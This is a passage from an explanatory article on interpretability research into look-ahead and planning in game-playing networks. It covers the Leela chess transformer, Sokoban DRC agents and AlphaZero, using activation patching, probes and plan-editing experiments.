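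They also kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of those moves a probability of at least 50%, because when Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may be following any of many wrong lines, and nobody knows which to look for. Finally, the opponent's reply had to be fairly obvious, since otherwise there would be no single 3rd move to find. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met all the criteria.

This filter favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece. In the original set the figure was 47%.

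For the patching, the researchers only used altered boards that lowered Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but barely affected the tiny network. They patched one square at one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. A move with probability *p* has log odds of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a 50% move has log odds of 0.

In the example puzzle, the altered square is h6. Patching h6 does the most damage in an early layer, where little else in the hidden state differs yet. In late layers, the most important square is g6, where the policy head reads the knight's move. Both results follow from the network's design. In the middle layers, however, the most important square is h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

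The same thing happens on average across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move lowers the log odds of the winning move by 1.88, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowers the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses the largest of 61 effects in each puzzle.

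Individual puzzles vary a lot around this average. Jenner said in *38.3*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), that some puzzles show basically no effect even after the filtering. His team looked at some of these by hand and found plausible explanations, but he accepted that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers.

The patching evidence also doesn't extend to the opponent's move. Patching that move's target square has no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the square differs from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

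### How information gets from h4 to g6

If Leela stores information about the rook on h4, attention has to carry that information to g6 before it can affect the knight move. Each of Leela's layers has 24 attention heads, and each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that determine how much information each square takes from every other square.

When the researchers patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) stood out. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the example).

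Setting that one weight to zero lowers the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together has a much smaller effect. The timing also fits, because the 3rd move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's square becomes more important after layer 12.

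The effect is striking for a change to one of about 1.5 million attention weights. But it is smaller in most puzzles, so Leela must usually have other ways to pass on the information, or not need it. The result also depends on the puzzles that involve sacrifices. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing that one weight.

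Another group of attention heads seems to compute what the rook would do once it arrived. Each of these heads links squares according to how a particular piece moves, so a "rook head" links squares along the same row or column. The researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads.

When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except back to the square the rook came from. Leela could still represent the rook's move, but not what the rook would attack afterwards. This lowered the log odds of the winning first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces, or to a random square, had little effect.

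This test used only puzzles that continue beyond the 3rd move, so that the move would still have consequences to work out. This excluded the knight sacrifice on g6, which ends with the rook move. This experiment comes closest to showing that Leela uses part of a future position. Leela's choice depends on information that travels from the rook's target square along the lines a rook could move along, even though the rook isn't there yet.

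### A probe that names the 3rd move

To find out whether the information on h4 identifies the rook's move, the researchers trained a probe with the same structure as the weight in L12H12. For a given first-move target square *t*₁, the probe gives each square *y* on the board a probability of being the target square *t*₃ of the 3rd move:

Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax( (*U h*(*y*))ᵀ (*V h*(*t*₁)) + *c* )

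*h*(*y*) is the list of 768 numbers that Leela holds for square *y* at some layer, and *h*(*t*₁) is the list for the square where the first move lands. The learned matrices *U* and *V* reduce each list to 32 numbers. The probe multiplies the two short lists term by term and adds up the products to score how well the squares match. The constant *c* is also learned. The softmax turns the scores for all 64 squares into probabilities. In the example, *t*₁ is g6, and the probe is right if h4 gets the highest probability.

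The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12, it identified the correct square 92% of the time. The same probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was right only 15% of the time, so the probe can't be finding the move by itself from the layout of the pieces. A second probe of the same form then finds the square where the piece starts.

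The probe has only about 49,000 learned parameters in *U* and *V*, so it has little capacity to learn chess itself. But a random network is a weak baseline, because a trained network probably makes many useful facts about the current position easy to read, such as which squares near the king are undefended. A probe might guess the 3rd move from those facts. A stronger baseline would be the same probe trained on a chess network that can't solve the puzzles.

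The probe's high accuracy also depends on the filter, which left only puzzles where the 3rd move is predictable and where Leela would find it once it reached that position. Jenner told Filan that if the probe were the only result, he would be quite worried about using it to draw conclusions about how the network works.

The experiment that would connect the two kinds of evidence hasn't worked so far. If the probe has found Leela's representation of the rook's move, changing it to represent a different future move should make Leela choose a different first move that prepares for the new one. Jenner said his team has no such result. Removing the probe's direction from the hidden state often makes Leela play worse, but random changes do similar harm.

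### Longer lines and different kinds of puzzle

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, by Diogo Cruz, applies the same methods to the 5th and 7th moves. Cruz first sorted the puzzles by where the moves land, numbering each new target square in order from 1. The knight sacrifice is a "112" puzzle, because the knight and the pawn that captures it both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. In a "123" puzzle all three moves land on different squares, and in a "122" puzzle the solver's second move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to.

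These types turned out to matter a great deal, as the table shows.

| Where the last three moves land | 3-move type | 5-move type | Effect of patching the last move's square |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent lands on the solver's square, then the solver moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | strong |
| All on different squares | 123 | 11234 | moderate |
| The solver lands on the opponent's square | 122 | 11233 | weak |

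The order is the same for the 3rd and 5th moves, and L12H12 mostly follows it too. The head can carry information back from the 5th move's square as well as the 3rd's, as long as the earlier moves fit the pattern of a piece moving and being captured. Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela has learned a general mechanism it can apply at different points in a line. There are exceptions, such as the "12334" puzzles, where the head behaves as it would for the 3rd move even though the pattern predicts 5th-move behavior.

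Leela also seems to treat checkmates differently from other wins. In several types of puzzle, L12H12 matters more when the line ends in mate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. In the 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head has a strong effect, so the computation is probably spread over many components.

The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. Patching the 7th move's square has a small effect in most types of puzzle, and in the type Cruz presents in most detail, a probe finds that square only slightly more often in Leela than in a random network. Leela seems to hold some information about the 7th move, but there is much less reason to say that it calculates seven moves deep.

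Probes found the opponent's moves with high accuracy, even though patching those squares had no strong direct effect. Leela may use that information indirectly, or the information may be available but unused.

### Two lines at once

This evidence covers only a single line of play, which is enough to show look-ahead but not search. To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz looked for positions with two promising first moves. Leela had to give each move a probability of at least 30% and be confident about the reply and follow-up in both lines. The solver's four moves had to land on different squares, and neither line could be a quick checkmate. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions.

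Suppose line A begins with one move and line B with another. Patching the square of B's first move made Leela more likely to choose A. This would happen in any network, because the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the others. But patching the square of B's 3rd move often made A more likely too. B's later move therefore seems to support B's first move even when Leela is about equally inclined to play A.

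This suggests that one forward pass can represent the later moves of two lines. It doesn't show that Leela evaluates the lines and compares them, since each line could add to the score of its own first move. The effects were also smaller than in the puzzles with one line, and the four puzzle types in the detailed results each contain between 36 and 111 positions.

Jenner described to Filan an informal test that avoids the problem of competing probabilities by using Leela's forecast of the game's result. His team used positions where two different first moves each start a winning sequence. Interfering with one of the moves left the forecast high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. This would happen if Leela's forecast were based on the best available line. The result is probably the most direct sign of search in Leela so far, but the team tested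 only a few positions and never published the work.

### Splitting Leela's computation into features

The methods so far require the researcher to know in advance which square to examine. Lin and colleagues instead broke the network's computation into small pieces and then looked at what each piece responds to. They used BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network than the one in the other studies.

A single activation usually plays a part in representing many different things, so looking at activations one by one reveals little. The researchers trained a substitute for each part of each layer that expresses the part's output as a sum of a few "features". For the part that processes each square separately, the substitute is

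*z* = TopK(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*ŷ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

where *x* is what enters the part on one square and *ŷ* approximates what comes out. The list *z* has 16,384 entries, one per feature, and TopK keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. A similar substitute handles attention.

To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active, guessed a rule describing them, and checked the rule on other positions. One feature marks the opponent's knights and matches its rule perfectly. The tactical features match their rules less closely. For example, when the feature for squares where the player's queen or rook could give checkmate was active, its rule held only 64.5% of the time.

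For any candidate move, the researchers could then remove features one at a time, keep those whose removal most changed the move's probability, and record which features affected each other. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and a black knight on g7 blocks the black rook on f7 from capturing it. BT4 assigns the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. The table shows how the probability of the mating move changed when the researchers altered features or the board.

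| Change | Probability of the mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features from carrying information from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Push the same three features strongly in the opposite direction | 0.7% |
| Copy the "covered by the opponent's rook" feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |

The copied rook feature is the most convincing of these, because it represents something specific and false, that Black's rook defends h7, and the probability falls as it should. The two changes to the g2 pawn give nearly the same result, which confirms that the feature stands for the pawn. It is less clear why an unimportant pawn should steer Leela away from checkmate. Lin and colleagues think the pawn makes White's defence look so solid that the network becomes complacent, but when they altered the later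 features in this explanation, the probabilities changed by only two to four percentage points.

This position provides little evidence about look-ahead to later moves, because the game ends after White's first move. It does show that Leela's tactical judgments can depend on facts about particular squares, such as which pieces attack and defend h7.

The researchers also applied their method to the knight sacrifice on g6. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and other features carried this information to g6. So a different method, applied to a different Leela network, found the rook's future move on the same square as the patching study. This is only one position, but nothing in the method directed the researchers to h4.

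A third position involves something closer to the strategic thinking that Wichers and colleagues had in mind. White's only good move is to sacrifice a knight on e5, and BT4 gives it 42.7%, more than any other move. Strong human players might well prefer a natural developing move. In the researchers' reading of the pathway, the sacrifice opens the d-file for a rook, prepares a queen check on f7, and makes it easier to develop the bishop to g2.

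Two of the three items are particular moves. The third, opening a file, sounds like an aim, but it is tied to one file and one rook. The description is also partly human interpretation, because the researchers grouped related features and named the groups.

### Separate pathways for separate moves

Lin and colleagues also measured how much the pathways for Leela's two favourite moves have in common. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the sets of the 100 most influential features for each move, the overlap is

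*O* = |*V*₁ ∩ *V*₂| / |*V*₁ ∪ *V*₂|

that is, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 7.05% over all positions, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen features. It was only 1.63% when Leela strongly preferred one move, and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

Removing a feature also changed later features in its own pathway much more than those in the other move's pathway. In the positions where Leela was confident, the average change was 67.1% in the same pathway and 1.8% in the other.

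The researchers conclude that Leela reasons about candidate moves in parallel. Cruz's results on alternative lines fit that conclusion, but a network of simple heuristics might produce the same results. One set of features could favour a knight move because it gives check, and another could favour a rook move because it wins a pawn, without either set representing what happens next.

They found a clearer pattern in where the influential features are. For 1,000 random positions, they calculated what share of the features' total effect on the chosen move came from that move's starting and target squares. The share rose through the network and was close to 1 by the last layer. Some of this is inevitable, since the policy head reads only those two squares. But a board decoder applied to the last layers would be decoding numbers that increasingly serve to score moves, and features on the other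 squares would have little effect on which move is chosen.

These results also depend on how well the substitutes match the original network. The substitutes account for more than 60% of the variation in each part's output, but they do worst on attention in the middle layers, where the patching study found representations of future moves.

### Is it look-ahead or a long pattern?

The most serious objection is consistent with nearly all of these results. Commenting on the post by Jenner and colleagues, a critic writing as p.b. argued that Leela may simply recognise patterns that span several moves. It could first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, another white piece controls g8, and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn when the move fails, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can drop back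 to h6 and block the check.

A network like this would also need information about h4, so patching that square would harm it too. But it would lack a general procedure for working out combinations unlike those in its training.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between the two. A rule about a rook on h4 could also apply to the rest of the h-file, then to mates on other files, then to mates by other pieces, and at some point it becomes an algorithm. He places Leela somewhere in the middle. As evidence that its mechanisms are fairly general, he points to the attention heads, which do similar work in many positions. Cruz's finding that L12H12 responds to the same pattern of captures at different depths also gives this some support.

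Under the definition of look-ahead used here, the dispute depends on what Leela represents on h4. If it represents that a rook will arrive there, and this influences the knight move, that is look-ahead, even if Leela learned the whole combination as a pattern. Representing only that h4 is undefended would not count, because that is a fact about the current board. The probe for the rook's starting square and the test with the rook heads favour the first interpretation, but neither rules out the second.

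In September 2024, p.b. published a test of the idea using composed chess problems. These are less like the games in Leela's training, so a network that relied on familiar patterns should have more trouble with them. The test also used the value head, which should forecast a win if Leela picks the first move because it has found a forced mate.

Of about 194,000 problems, 1,895 were ordinary chess positions with exactly one winning move. Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half of them. It estimated White's chance of winning at only about 40% when it solved a mate, regardless of the mate's length, and about 30% when it failed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to almost zero even though Leela had chosen the winning move. Leela also solved longer mates more often than short ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a player who calculates.

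Jenner thought many of these problems were too hard for Leela, and that it often found the first move by luck because the move looked natural. His team had removed such cases by discarding every puzzle where the tiny network found the move. p.b. had considered doing the same, but worried that selecting problems a weak network fails on would bias the test against the strong one.

Jenner and p.b. ended up with fairly similar views. Jenner agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and p.b. agreed that the results are compatible with a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead. The test is good evidence that Leela often plays the first move of a combination without calculating the result.

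The finding about longer mates may reflect how the problems were composed more than how Leela works. p.b. suggested that composers tend to give short mates more surprising first moves. On ordinary Lichess puzzles, Lin and colleagues report that BT4's accuracy falls steadily as mates get longer, from 99.6% for mates in one to 89.0% for mates in three and 70.7% for mates in five. Limited look-ahead would produce this decline, but longer patterns are also rarer and harder to learn, which could contribute to it.

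*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* raises a different criticism, about the tools. It examines how DeepMind's 270-million-parameter chess transformer represents pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its king to capture. A probe detected pins well, and changing the hidden state along the probe's direction altered the network's evaluation. But an equally large change along a different direction, representing any alignment between a king and a long-range piece, had a bigger effect. The network's recommended move rarely changed in either case.

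This problem affects the patching results for Leela less, because they measure the move itself and compare the 3rd move's square with every other square. But they lack a control for squares that matter for a similar reason, such as a square where the rook could also give check without leading to mate. If patching that square did as much damage as patching h4, the effect would have more to do with checks in general than with the future move.

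### Moves on squares, but no future board

In sharp positions like these, the evidence suggests that Leela doesn't plan only in abstract terms. A small probe can read the square where a piece will land two moves later from Leela's activations, and interfering with the activations at that square often changes the first move. An abstract aim such as "attack the king" wouldn't explain why h4 matters so much more than the squares around it.

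The results also make it more plausible that the chess decoder failed because the network stored future moves without storing the resulting board positions. But Wichers and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-style network rather than one of these Leela transformers, and nobody has reported the same patching and probing experiments on that network.

Nobody has shown that Leela represents a whole future board either. Black's pawn capture on g6 removes the knight and opens the h-file, and both changes matter to the mate. The probes recover the squares that pieces move from and to, but the researchers didn't test for changes like these, so Leela may store only the moves.

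The method also provides little evidence about positions where an abstract plan is most likely. The filter keeps only puzzles with one winning move, an obvious reply and a predictable follow-up. It also excludes puzzles that Leela fails, including those where later layers override the right move found by an earlier layer. Jenner reports that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

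A slow attack on the kingside would not pass the filter. It can begin in several ways, each with several possible replies, so there is no particular third move for a probe to predict and no single square to patch.

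## Plans stored as directions on squares in Sokoban agents

Researchers have decoded much longer plans than Leela's from a network that plays Sokoban, a simpler game about pushing boxes. They read whole routes from the network's hidden state, and when they rewrote some of these routes, the network often followed the new ones.

Sokoban is a one-player puzzle, so plans don't have to allow for an opponent's replies, and training involves no self-play. Each level in these studies has eight by eight squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by stepping onto its square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost.

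### An agent with no search to imitate

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Like the LSTM in the Game of Life experiment, it is recurrent. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Before every move, the network runs through the three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. It keeps its hidden state for the next move, whereas AlphaZero's network keeps no hidden state between positions.

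The DRC agent learns from rewards alone. It gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, with small penalties for each step and for pushing a box off a target. This training is called model-free because the agent has no built-in model of the game to search with, so it doesn't learn to imitate a search the way AlphaZero's policy head does.

Guez and colleagues found that the agent solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps before moving. Each of these "thinking steps" adds three ticks of computation. The benefit suggests planning, but other mechanisms could also produce it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside an agent that solves 97.3% of unseen levels. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences,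 and acted on them.

### Two directions for every square

The researchers guessed that the agent would plan square by square, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends only on its neighbours. For each square, they defined one concept for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and another for the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept can take the value up, down, left, right or never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after the episode ended.

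They trained linear probes to read these labels. The smallest, a 1x1 probe, uses only the 32 numbers *g* that one layer holds for the square, and gives each of the five labels *k* a score

*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*

The single-square probe has 160 parameters, 32 weights for each of five labels. A 3x3 probe also takes the eight surrounding squares as input. The researchers trained the probes on data from 3,000 episodes and tested them on data from another 1,000. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on the raw input. The table shows the probes' F1 scores at the second layer, averaged over the four directions. A perfect score is 1.

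| Concept | Probe | F1 from hidden state | F1 from raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box leaves the square | 1x1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Direction a box leaves the square | 3x3 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Direction the agent arrives from | 1x1 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Direction the agent arrives from | 3x3 | 0.86 | 0.35 |

The 1x1 baseline is very weak, since one square of the input shows only whether it holds a wall, a box and so on. The 3x3 baseline is fairer, but it still covers only a small part of the board, whereas the hidden state at one square may contain information from all of it. Adding the neighbouring squares' hidden states improves the probe's predictions only a little, which is better evidence that the agent stores a direction on each square.

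Bush and colleagues also tested alternative concepts. Probes that only had to predict whether the agent would ever return to a square, or ever push a box off it again, did just slightly better, so the network seems to store the direction too. Redefining the agent concept as the direction in which the agent leaves a square lowered the 1x1 scores moderately, and redefining the box concept as the direction from which a box arrives lowered them slightly.

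The agent also did not seem to store its plan as a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". The researchers trained probes on a layer's entire hidden state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 parameters, 64 times as many as a 1x1 probe, but did only modestly better than the baseline. Someone who tested only for this format could easily have concluded that the agent had no plan.

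### How arrows make a route

An invented four-by-four room shows how the labels fit together. The agent stands on a2, with a box on b2 and a target on d4. Each arrow shows which way the agent will push the box from that square.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | | | | target |
| **3** | | | | ↑ |
| **2** | agent | box → | → | ↑ |
| **1** | | | | |

The box goes right twice and then up twice. The agent follows it to c2, then steps down to c1 and right to d1 so that it can push the box up from below. The other concept records the agent's path, with b2, c2 and d1 entered from the left, c1 from above, and d2 and d3 from below. Together, the two sets of labels describe a complete solution, but the hidden state need not represent the board at any intermediate step.

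Bush and colleagues decoded the labels tick by tick and saw routes grow from both ends. In the small room, an arrow might appear on b2 and then c2, while others spread back from the target to d3 and d2, until the two parts met. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, an algorithm that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal. The agent often extended several routes at once.

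The agent also changed its planned routes when walls blocked them. If a wall appeared on d3 before the agent moved, the box could still go up to b4 and then right along the top row. The arrow on b2 would have to change from right to up, and those on c2 and d2 would disappear. When the researchers added walls like this to real levels, the decoded plan switched to a longer route. In other levels, the agent first routed two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. It adapted less reliably when the researchers removed a wall to open a shortcut, and sometimes kept to the old route.

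The researchers chose these examples from levels they had built to make plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often the agent revises a plan this way. A more systematic test used levels with a box and a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. If the agent plans backwards from the far end, a longer corridor should need more computation, and it did. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two steps when it was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen.

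When the agent stood still for five thinking steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour also improved over the 15 extra ticks. During training, the agent began to benefit from thinking steps at about the same time as the two concepts became readable. Many abilities improve together in training, so this timing is weaker evidence than the corridor test.

### Rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues then changed the labels directly. They added a probe's weights for a label to the hidden state of one square:

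*g*(new) = *g* + *w*ₖ

The researchers designed 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" label along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used the weights of untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

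| Layer changed | Long walk | Long walk, control | Long push | Long push, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples shown, the plan decoded after the change also followed the long route. The agent therefore appears to have formed a different plan and carried it out, rather than just making a wrong move at the first square. Jenner's team has no comparable result for Leela.

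The same method could improve the agent's play. Without thinking steps, the agent solved none of 200 levels with a corridor that could be blocked. It solved levels it had failed when the target at the corridor's entrance was labeled with the step into the corridor. Extra thinking time had a similar effect.

These levels all offered a clear choice between two routes. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited plans on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but changing a box's direction worked only 49.3% of the time. The agent tended to resist changes that would leave a box stuck. When the researchers tried every other direction and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. The agent may resist these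 changes because it evaluates its plan, but another possible reason is that each edit changed only one square and left contradictory information on the others.

That study also found that the agent sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle before a push it can't undo. Its decoded plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

### How the weights draw a route

A probe can mix the numbers that drive the agent's behaviour with others that are only correlated with them. In a later study, Taufeeque and colleagues avoided this by inspecting the network's 96 channels one by one. A channel is one of the 32 numbers stored for each square in a layer, viewed across the whole board. In 20 of these channels, a strong activation on a square means the agent will push a box off it in one particular direction. Ten others do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine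 directions. The researchers call these 59 channels *path channels*, and the activations in them can be read as a plan without a probe.

They then examined the convolution weights that connect the channels. In the small room, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Weights that detect boxes and targets activate "right" on b2, beside the agent, and "up" on d3, below the target.
2. A "plan extension kernel" copies the activation one square along its direction, from b2 to c2. Another works backwards, from d3 to d2.
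3. Weaker kernels turn corners, passing activation from "right" on c2 to "up" on d2.
4. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop the route from running through them. If the route hits a wall, the same kernels carry the negative values back along it and erase its last few squares.
5. Where two directions compete on one square, such as "right" and "up" on b2, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

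The kernels encode where a box lands after a push, so the network has learned part of the game's rules even though it was never trained to predict the next board.

Storing only one direction per square would fail if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate long-term channels, which hold the later push until the agent has made the earlier one. The later push then moves to a short-term channel.

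Several tests support this account. Clearing the path channels' memory between steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Clearing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels cleared doesn't fully explain the difference. Edits to the box channels redirected the agent 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than edits based on the earlier probe. For the agent's own movements, the improvement over the probe was much larger, from 20.7% to 53.2%.

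The researchers also tested the erasing mechanism by finding places where a route had faded beside a square with a negative value and making that value positive. This kept the route from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative values have other uses.

The researchers also used this account to predict how to fix a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where routes faded before they reached their target. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve one type of level on boards of up to 40 by 40 squares. Four more networks, trained separately, developed similar channels and kernels. The account is still incomplete because the researchers couldn't interpret 21 channels and don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

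### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues think the route-building closely resembles search, but Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They based this on finding no such values in the hidden state.

The later work narrows the disagreement. Two routes for one box can be active at once, and the stronger suppresses the weaker, so the network compares alternatives, though crudely. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network completed both and chose the longer one. It seems to prefer short routes only because they are usually completed first.

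They nevertheless describe the activations as a kind of learned value function and call the network a mesa-optimiser, the type of system that motivated the chess decoding experiment. The evidence for an internal plan is strong, but whether following the stronger activation counts as pursuing a goal depends on how strictly one defines a goal.

### How abstract is an arrow?

An arrow on a square is much closer to a move than to an aim such as "attack the kingside", because it specifies what will be pushed, from where and in which direction. But the arrows don't specify when each push will happen. If two boxes each have a route, the arrows are the same whether the agent finishes one box before starting the other or alternates between them. This may be why the probes for "the action in five steps" did so badly. A decoder that tried to draw the board five steps ahead would have the same difficulty,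 because the plan may not determine which box will have moved by then.

So the plan is tied to particular squares, though it is abstract about the order of moves. A more abstract plan might specify only which box to deal with next, or which target to fill. Taufeeque and colleagues probed for both in 2024. The probes had F1 scores of 74.2 and 54.3 out of 100, compared with 86.4 for box directions, and edits based on them changed the agent's behaviour only about 5% of the time. There is little sign that the agent plans mainly at that level, although it could represent such choices in a form these probes missed.

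Sokoban suits this format unusually well. A push moves one box by one square and leaves the rest of the board alone, so a few arrows record nearly everything that will change. Because there is no opponent, the plan doesn't need a different arrow for each possible reply. The architecture also helps, because the hidden state has a place for every square, the convolutions pass information to neighbouring squares, and reusing the same weights at every tick encourages a stable format.

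A direction on a square specifies less in chess than in Sokoban, because a bishop can travel up to seven squares in one move. The opponent may also capture the bishop before the plan is complete. In the chess network Leela, information about future moves does appear on particular squares, but the evidence concerns where a piece will land rather than a series of directions across the board.

Bush and colleagues also trained a Sokoban agent with 24 residual blocks and no recurrent memory, a design much more like AlphaZero's network. Their 1x1 probes found the same two concepts. Predictions of box movements improved until about the tenth block, and predictions of the agent's movements until about the sixteenth, so the network may compute where the boxes should go before it computes how the agent should move. These preliminary results make it more plausible that a single forward pass can build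 a plan layer by layer.

All the probing depended on a good guess about the format of the agent's plans, and the right guess can differ even between similar games. In Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, Bush and colleagues found little trace of the direction concept from Sokoban. After some experimentation, they got better results by counting only the squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. But the plans seemed to lead to a particular pill or ghost rather than cover a fixed number of steps, and the researchers think their new concept only correlates with the one the agent uses.

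## Strategic concepts inside AlphaZero and Leela

Chess players describe long-term plans with concepts such as king safety, space and the activity of the pieces. Researchers have found many of these concepts in AlphaZero and Leela, but this doesn't by itself show that the networks plan strategically, because a network can represent a feature of the present position without planning to change it. For example, it may represent how exposed Black's king is and use that information only to estimate who is winning.

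Suppose White could attack the king by advancing the h-pawn, bringing a rook to the third rank or moving a knight across the board. If a network plans an attack, its hidden state should contain a signal that is present whichever of these moves it rates highest. The signal should predict where White's pieces go over the next several turns better than the current board does. Strengthening it should make all three moves more likely. Planning also involves judging consequences, so the signal should fade if a change to the board makes the attack fail. Since AlphaZero's network carries no memory from one move to the next, it would have to compute the same aim again on every turn.

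None of the studies in this section meets all of these conditions, though some come closer than others.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's layers

McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts throughout AlphaZero's network and training. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, which evaluated a position by adding up scores for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, mostly for simpler facts such as whether there is a fork or a pin.

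They took positions from 100,000 human games and trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer, using copies of the network saved at many points in a million steps of training. For concepts that take a range of values, they scored the probe by

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²

where *c* is the true value of the concept in a position, *ĉ* is the probe's estimate and *c̄* is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A penalty in training pushed each probe to rely on only a few of the 16,384 activations, so it couldn't easily assemble a concept from thousands of scattered clues. As one control, the researchers also trained probes to predict random numbers assigned to the positions.

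Stockfish's total score was surprisingly easy to read from the tenth layer on, with *r*² above 0.75 in networks trained for at least 64,000 steps. Many other concepts began to be readable at around 32,000 steps, and McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's opening play changed rapidly at about the same time. As with the Sokoban agent, the timing is only weak evidence that the concepts caused the change.

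The researchers also tried to predict the value head's output from the concepts. Material was the best predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. AlphaZero's evaluation of a position therefore comes to track strategic features, but this too is a correlation, and it concerns how good the position is rather than which move to play.

One probe, which comes closer to planning, predicts whether the opponent is threatening checkmate in one move. Its accuracy rises all the way through the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network performs at least one move of look-ahead instead of leaving this entirely to MCTS. The probe seems to show that the network has information about a possible future move. But a network could recognise many mating threats as patterns on the current board, such as a queen lined up with an undefended square beside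 the king. Look-ahead also requires AlphaZero to use the information to choose its move, which the probe doesn't show.

The probes' mistakes provide a similar hint. The researchers examined the positions where the probes' estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often during a queen exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so it helps if its network accounts for the coming capture, and the probe apparently picked this up. Here too, the anticipated event is concrete and very near.

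Probes for threats and material imbalances worked best at an early layer and much worse in later ones. The network may discard this information after using it, or it may convert it into a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Either way, a researcher who looked only at the last layer could wrongly conclude that the network had never computed it.

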